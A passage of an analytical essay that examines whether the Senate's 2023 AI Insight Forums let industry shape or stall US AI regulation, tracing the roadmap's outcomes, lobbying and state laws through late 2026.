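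Support for the figure went well beyond industry, if the senators' summary is accurate. They wrote that "all of the attendees" at the second forum agreed on spending at least as much as the commission had recommended. Those attendees included the president of the NAACP, the head of the AFL-CIO's technology institute, Nelson and Venkatasubramanian. Nobody outside the room can check this, and the organisers may have taken silence for agreement. But it is consistent with Venkatasubramanian's later statement that he had hoped for both research funding and protections for the public. So he objected to the lack of protections and to how the senators wanted to spend the money.

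Schumer probably needed little persuading to support the new spending, and he might well have asked for billions even if Schmidt had not taken part in the forums. AIP describes him as a key architect of the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which had already provided emergency money for semiconductor manufacturing and research. At the roadmap's launch, he presented the new spending as a way to "cement America's dominance in AI" and outcompete China.

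The $32 billion is thus poor evidence that companies used the forums to escape regulation. Research funding does not block regulation, and the critics' real objection is that the funding came without any. It is also poor evidence that large companies were trying to shut out small ones, since shared computing would help universities and start-ups, even if the big cloud providers sold some of it. The figure does show that a proposal from an industry-heavy commission became the common starting point. By 2023 even unions and civil rights groups reportedly accepted it, so inviting more of them to the forums would not have changed that starting point.

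### The licences that nobody got

Licensing is a better test of whether large companies were using the forums to keep out competitors. IBM had opposed it at the first forum, while some other companies favoured it. The senators recommended neither licences nor a new agency. Their closest recommendation was that committees decide when the law should require developers to have a model evaluated before release.

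Any company that had hoped for a licence to protect its lead did not get one, which is strong evidence against that version of the capture charge, at least for the roadmap. The roadmap fits the other version better, because IBM and Chamber of Progress got the outcome they wanted, while Public Knowledge, which wanted a specialist regulator, did not.

But IBM's satisfaction does not show that IBM caused the result. Two of the four senators were Republicans, and Young was already wary of over-broad rules. The Working Group also limited the roadmap to what it called "areas of consensus", so a proposal that split the guests or the senators was likely to be left out however good the arguments for it were. This favours anyone who would prefer no new law, because they only have to keep disagreeing, and companies that opposed licensing could have got their way without changing any senator's mind.

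### Lobbying outside the forums

Companies had many other ways to reach senators. Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with policy experts in January and February 2024, between the last forum and the roadmap. The experts included a current and a former congressional staffer, academics, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups in the United States and Europe. The researchers approached no one who worked for a company developing general-purpose AI. The interviewer showed the experts a list of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

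| Channel | Interviews that named it |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting: steering which problems and solutions officials consider | 15 |
| Advocacy: meetings, social events and other direct lobbying | 13 |
| Influence over academic research | 10 |
| Information management: choosing what to disclose | 9 |
| Status: the prestige of executives and technical experts | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

These numbers count the interviews that mentioned a channel and don't measure how well it works, and the sample was small and partly a convenience sample. The forums could have served agenda-setting, advocacy and status at once. Yet most of the experts did not think industry had captured American AI policy at that point. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors. One said AI developers were not currently trying to do this, and another thought the idea made little sense when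 training a model could cost a billion dollars anyway.

One expert mentioned that Schumer's former top aide had gone to work for Microsoft, and Wei and colleagues added that Microsoft was the only company with two representatives at the first forum. But the roadmap's appendix also lists two people each from Google, Meta, Palantir and Tesla. The aide's move may still have given Microsoft better access to Schumer's office, but the guest list isn't evidence that it did.

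The number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington rose by 120 per cent in 2023, and industry hired 85 per cent of them, according to a count by Cheng and Tanglis that Wei and colleagues cite. Industry's share of the forum guests was lower. Miller put it at 41 per cent for the first six forums, and the shadow report gives the same figure for all nine. According to the shadow report, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft spent $64 million on federal lobbying that year, though this covers every subject they lobbied on, including taxes and antitrust. Technology-sector contributions to Schumer's campaigns came to more than $780,000, according to a tally the report cites by Fight for the Future and the Revolving Door Project, two groups critical of the industry.

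The shadow report treats companies' lobbying and donations as part of the same problem as the forums, and they may indeed have affected what senators were willing to recommend. But this weakens the case against the forums in particular, because companies would have lobbied and donated even if Schumer had held ordinary hearings. Unions and civil rights groups also made up a much larger share of the people in his meetings than of the lobbyists in Washington.

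More recent research suggests that companies do not dominate every channel. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,664 written comments about AI that organisations and individuals sent to federal agencies. Among comments of the same length, those from businesses cited less evidence overall, while universities, government bodies and civil society groups supplied more research and legal sources. The study did not measure whose advice the agencies followed.

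## What became of the roadmap, and did the forums delay regulation?

Congress has clearly met one of the roadmap's main requests for new rules, the one on sexual deepfakes, but the forums contributed little to the bill it passed. Most of the other requests stalled in 2024, including several that technology companies supported.

| What the senators asked for | What happened |
|---|---|
| $32 billion a year for AI outside defence by fiscal 2026 | No emergency money in 2024; Congress then ran fiscal 2025 on an extension of the old budget |
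| CREATE AI Act, to put the National AI Research Resource into law | Passed a House committee in September 2024 but not Congress; reintroduced in 2025 |
| Watermarks and similar labels for AI election content | Senate Rules Committee took up three election bills in May 2024; none became law that year |
| Action on intimate deepfakes | TAKE IT DOWN Act, signed in May 2025 |
| Consider protecting voice and likeness | NO FAKES Act, introduced in July 2024 and again in April 2025 |
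| Comprehensive privacy law | Still none |
| Work out when to require testing of models | No general federal requirement |
| Study of gaps in financial regulation, from the Working Group's own bill (S. 3050) | Bill lapsed in January 2025; two of its military provisions had become law in the December 2023 defence bill |

The TAKE IT DOWN Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people, including AI-generated ones, without their consent, and gives websites 48 hours to remove them after a victim complains. *US Senate AI Working Group Releases Policy Roadmap* (Miller, Lennett and Hendrix, 2024) lists "consideration of legislation" on such images among the senators' requests. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, introduced the bill a month after the roadmap's release. But Cruz said he was responding to the case of Elliston Berry, a Texas schoolgirl whose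 classmate had made fake nude pictures of her. Axios (2024) reported that House Republicans dropped the bill from a spending deal in December 2024. It passed the following spring with Melania Trump's support. Its duties fall on people who post the images and on the sites that host them, so it requires little of AI developers as such.

Cruz was also one of the main obstacles to the Working Group's other plans. According to an end-of-year review by Axios (2024), he and a few other Republicans kept several AI measures out of bills that Congress had to pass. One was the Future of AI Innovation Act, which Young wrote with Maria Cantwell, the Democratic chair of the Commerce Committee. It would have given the US AI Safety Institute a basis in law, and industry backed it. Cruz thought it extended the Biden administration's approach to regulation. In committee he tried to replace it with a ten-year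 moratorium on Biden's AI order and anything similar, but no other senator supported him. Young promised to reintroduce the bill and said he was happy to rename it.

Congress didn't provide the money either. The senators' target for fiscal 2025 was $16 billion, while the entire budget of the National Science Foundation, which funds much of the country's academic computer science, was about $9 billion. The CREATE AI Act was a leading candidate for inclusion in that year's defence bill but was left out. Researchers still got some shared computing because the foundation had started a pilot version of the resource in January 2024.

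Companies that wanted research money or a permanent testing institute therefore got little from the roadmap in 2024. Those that wanted no new duties did well, but they might have done just as well without the forums.

### The charge that the forums used up the time

Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West, who run the AI Now Institute, made the accusation most directly. In a statement that Miller and Hendrix published, they said the forums "functioned as a stalling tactic". They argued that there was already momentum to regulate AI, along with plenty of evidence and proposals, and that the senators diverted this momentum into a closed process while time to pass a law ran out. The words "functioned as" leave open whether anyone meant to stall, but the charge would matter either way.

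The timing supports the critics who say the forums delayed regulation. The Congress then in session ran from January 2023 to January 2025, and almost eleven months of it passed between Schumer's announcement of the forums and the roadmap. Fewer than eight months remained, interrupted by a summer recess and an election campaign. Schumer's own summary of the process, in Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks Supporting Bipartisan AI Legislation* from mid-2024, also supports the critics. He said that the forums came first, then the roadmap, and "now our committees are beginning to work on specific legislation".

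That is not literally true, though it would nearly settle the argument if it were. Committees had started much earlier. Heinrich introduced the CREATE AI Act in July 2023, and Klobuchar introduced her bill to ban election deepfakes on 12 September, the day before the first forum.

Hawley and Blumenthal had published their framework four days earlier. They proposed licences for advanced general-purpose models and for models with high-risk uses such as facial recognition. People harmed by a model could have sued its developer, and developers would have had to disclose information about their training data and their systems' limits. The senators also wanted export controls and protections for children.

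This was the most developed rival to Schumer's approach, but it was a one-page outline, not yet a bill. It needed 58 more votes in the Senate, and even the companies disagreed about licensing. The two senators had a finished bill on one part of it, which would have denied AI companies the legal immunity that websites have for what their users post. Hawley asked the Senate to pass that bill by unanimous consent in December 2023, a week after the last forum. Cruz objected, and a single objection blocks a bill under that procedure.

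Klobuchar's election bill is a better example for the critics. The Rules Committee, which she chaired, did not vote on it until the day the roadmap came out, eight months after she introduced it. Earlier that month, Schumer had said that Klobuchar was almost ready to go, according to Miller and colleagues. She may have been waiting for the roadmap, or she may have needed the time to negotiate.

But the bill's later history suggests that the wait made little difference. At the end of July, Klobuchar asked for unanimous consent to pass two of the three election bills, and a Republican objected, as he presumably would have in the autumn of 2023. Schumer could have set aside several days for a normal debate and tried to find 60 votes, but he chose not to. That decision probably did more to stop these bills than the forums did. In Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks Commending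 Efforts*, he called the outcome sad and hoped for "a path forward".

### Would Congress have acted anyway?

Congress also had trouble passing technology laws on subjects the forums had not covered. In July 2024 the Senate voted 91–3 for a bill on children's safety online, but House leaders let it expire. The DEFIANCE Act would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue. One senator blocked it in June 2024, the full Senate passed it in July, and the House did not take it up. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Senator Adam Schiff (2026), a California Democrat, wrote that Congress had failed on social media and was still failing. Even if the Senate had moved faster on AI, House leaders could have stopped any bill they disliked.

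Schumer had also avoided difficult votes on technology before he held any forums. Demand Progress (2025), a progressive campaign group, reminded him of this in a letter co-signed by twelve other organisations. In 2022 the Judiciary Committee approved two bills to stop large platforms from favouring their own products and controlling app stores, by 16–6 and 20–2. Schumer never brought either to the floor. He said he doubted that the votes were there, while senators as far apart politically as Hawley and Warren said they were. The letter weakens the argument that the forums delayed regulation, because it describes a similar delay before they began, but it doesn't clear Schumer of blame. If he was reluctant to force votes that big technology companies opposed, he would probably have been just as reluctant in 2023 with an ordinary committee bill.

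Schumer's own explanation was that Republicans had backed out. He told the Senate on 10 December 2024 that he and the Republican Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, had agreed to finish AI legislation by the end of the year (Congressional Record, 2024). He had felt "quite good about that" until the November election, after which, he said, Senate Republicans left the talks. This is a partisan account, but it fits the incentives Axios (2024) reported a week after the election, when Republicans had little reason to make deals because they could wait a few weeks and control the Senate themselves. His account also gives the critics their best reply, which is that an election would not have disrupted a deal that was ready a year earlier.

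The Center for AI and Digital Policy objected to the closed briefings in 2023. In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), both from the Center, acknowledge that Schumer blamed the Republicans but argue that the closed forums "contributed to the outcome". In their view, the lack of public hearings left reporters and voters knowing little about what senators were proposing on AI or why a law was needed.

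But committees were holding public hearings on AI throughout. Hickok and Rotenberg would have a stronger argument if they said only that the public could not watch the meeting with the most famous guests, which could have taught people the most. Even then, they would have to explain how better-informed voters would have changed the minds of the few Republicans who blocked the bills.

To show that the forums caused the delay, critics would need evidence such as a committee chair's testimony that Schumer's office asked for a bill to wait, or a draft dated autumn 2023 with the support of 60 senators and a willing House. Kak and West named no such bill. Hickok and Rotenberg list several kinds of bills that failed "despite bipartisan support", but having a few sponsors from each party is far from having 60 votes. There is also evidence of ordinary deadlock, since similar bills failed before the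 forums and on other subjects, and evidence of failures after the forums has been accumulating since 2025.

### Congress and the states since 2025

Republicans took control of the Senate in January 2025, and Cruz became chairman of the Commerce Committee. Much of the argument then shifted from what federal rules should require to whether states could make their own. The House passed a budget bill that would have banned states from regulating AI. Cruz and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated a milder version that cut the ban to five years and made exceptions for children's safety and people's likenesses, IAPP reported, but Blackburn abandoned the deal in less than a day. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ban.

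Demand Progress took the Senate's vote against a ban on state AI laws as proof that big technology companies tend to lose when senators have to vote in public. The vote is good evidence that the ban was unpopular, but it created no new duties for anyone, and leaving states alone is easier than agreeing on a federal rule. Supporters of a ban tried again through the defence bill that December and failed again, according to Insurance Journal's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025). President Trump then issued an executive order against state AI laws, which a Tech Policy Press headline predicted would be "DOA in Court".

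By then California had passed a law requiring the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. New York's governor signed a similar one in December 2025. Any company that had hoped to avoid regulation by slowing Congress down now had to deal with the states. The industry group Chamber of Progress had praised the roadmap for its restraint, but in June 2026 its head, Adam Kovacevich, complained about "a creep of blue state laws" and said little energy was going into writing federal standards, according to NPR's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026).

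*AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that Hawley and Blumenthal were still asking congressional leaders for a vote on an AI bill in September 2026. Leaders of both parties had shown little interest in a comprehensive proposal from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Republicans could not agree among themselves, and Democrats seemed ready to wait until January, when they expected to control at least one chamber. Republicans had chosen to wait for the same reason in late 2024. The forums had been over for almost three years, so they can hardly explain this delay. A critic could still say that 2023 was the one moment when both parties were open to a law and that the Senate wasted it. Cruz's objection in December 2023 makes this hard to believe about the strictest proposals, but both parties may have been open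 to modest ones.

The Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, and AI became an issue in their choice of a Senate leader. Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado wrote to the two candidates that the Senate was "acting too slowly", asked for a "day-one plan", and suggested a select committee on AI to work alongside the existing ones (Hickenlooper's Senate office, 2026). Schumer's challenger, Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, proposed mandatory independent evaluation of leading AI companies, liability for developers, and a bipartisan joint committee (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*). He also wanted to change Senate procedures so that powerful companies could not hold up bills indefinitely (Popli, 2026, *Van Hollen Puts AI at Center of His Challenge to Schumer*). That change would affect the Senate floor, where the 2024 election bills had failed.

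Schumer won the secret ballot on 1 December and will be majority leader again in January 2027, according to MPR News' *Schumer is reelected Democratic leader, defeating an insurgent challenge from Van Hollen* (2026). Six days later he set out his plans, which Rainey (2026) reported in *Schumer Lays Out Senate Democrats' 2027 Agenda*. The first hundred days are for matters such as the minimum wage, health care and stock trading by lawmakers, and AI regulation tops his list of bills for later in 2027. He put it in the later group because it needs more complex deliberation and negotiation, much the same reason he gave for the forums in 2023.
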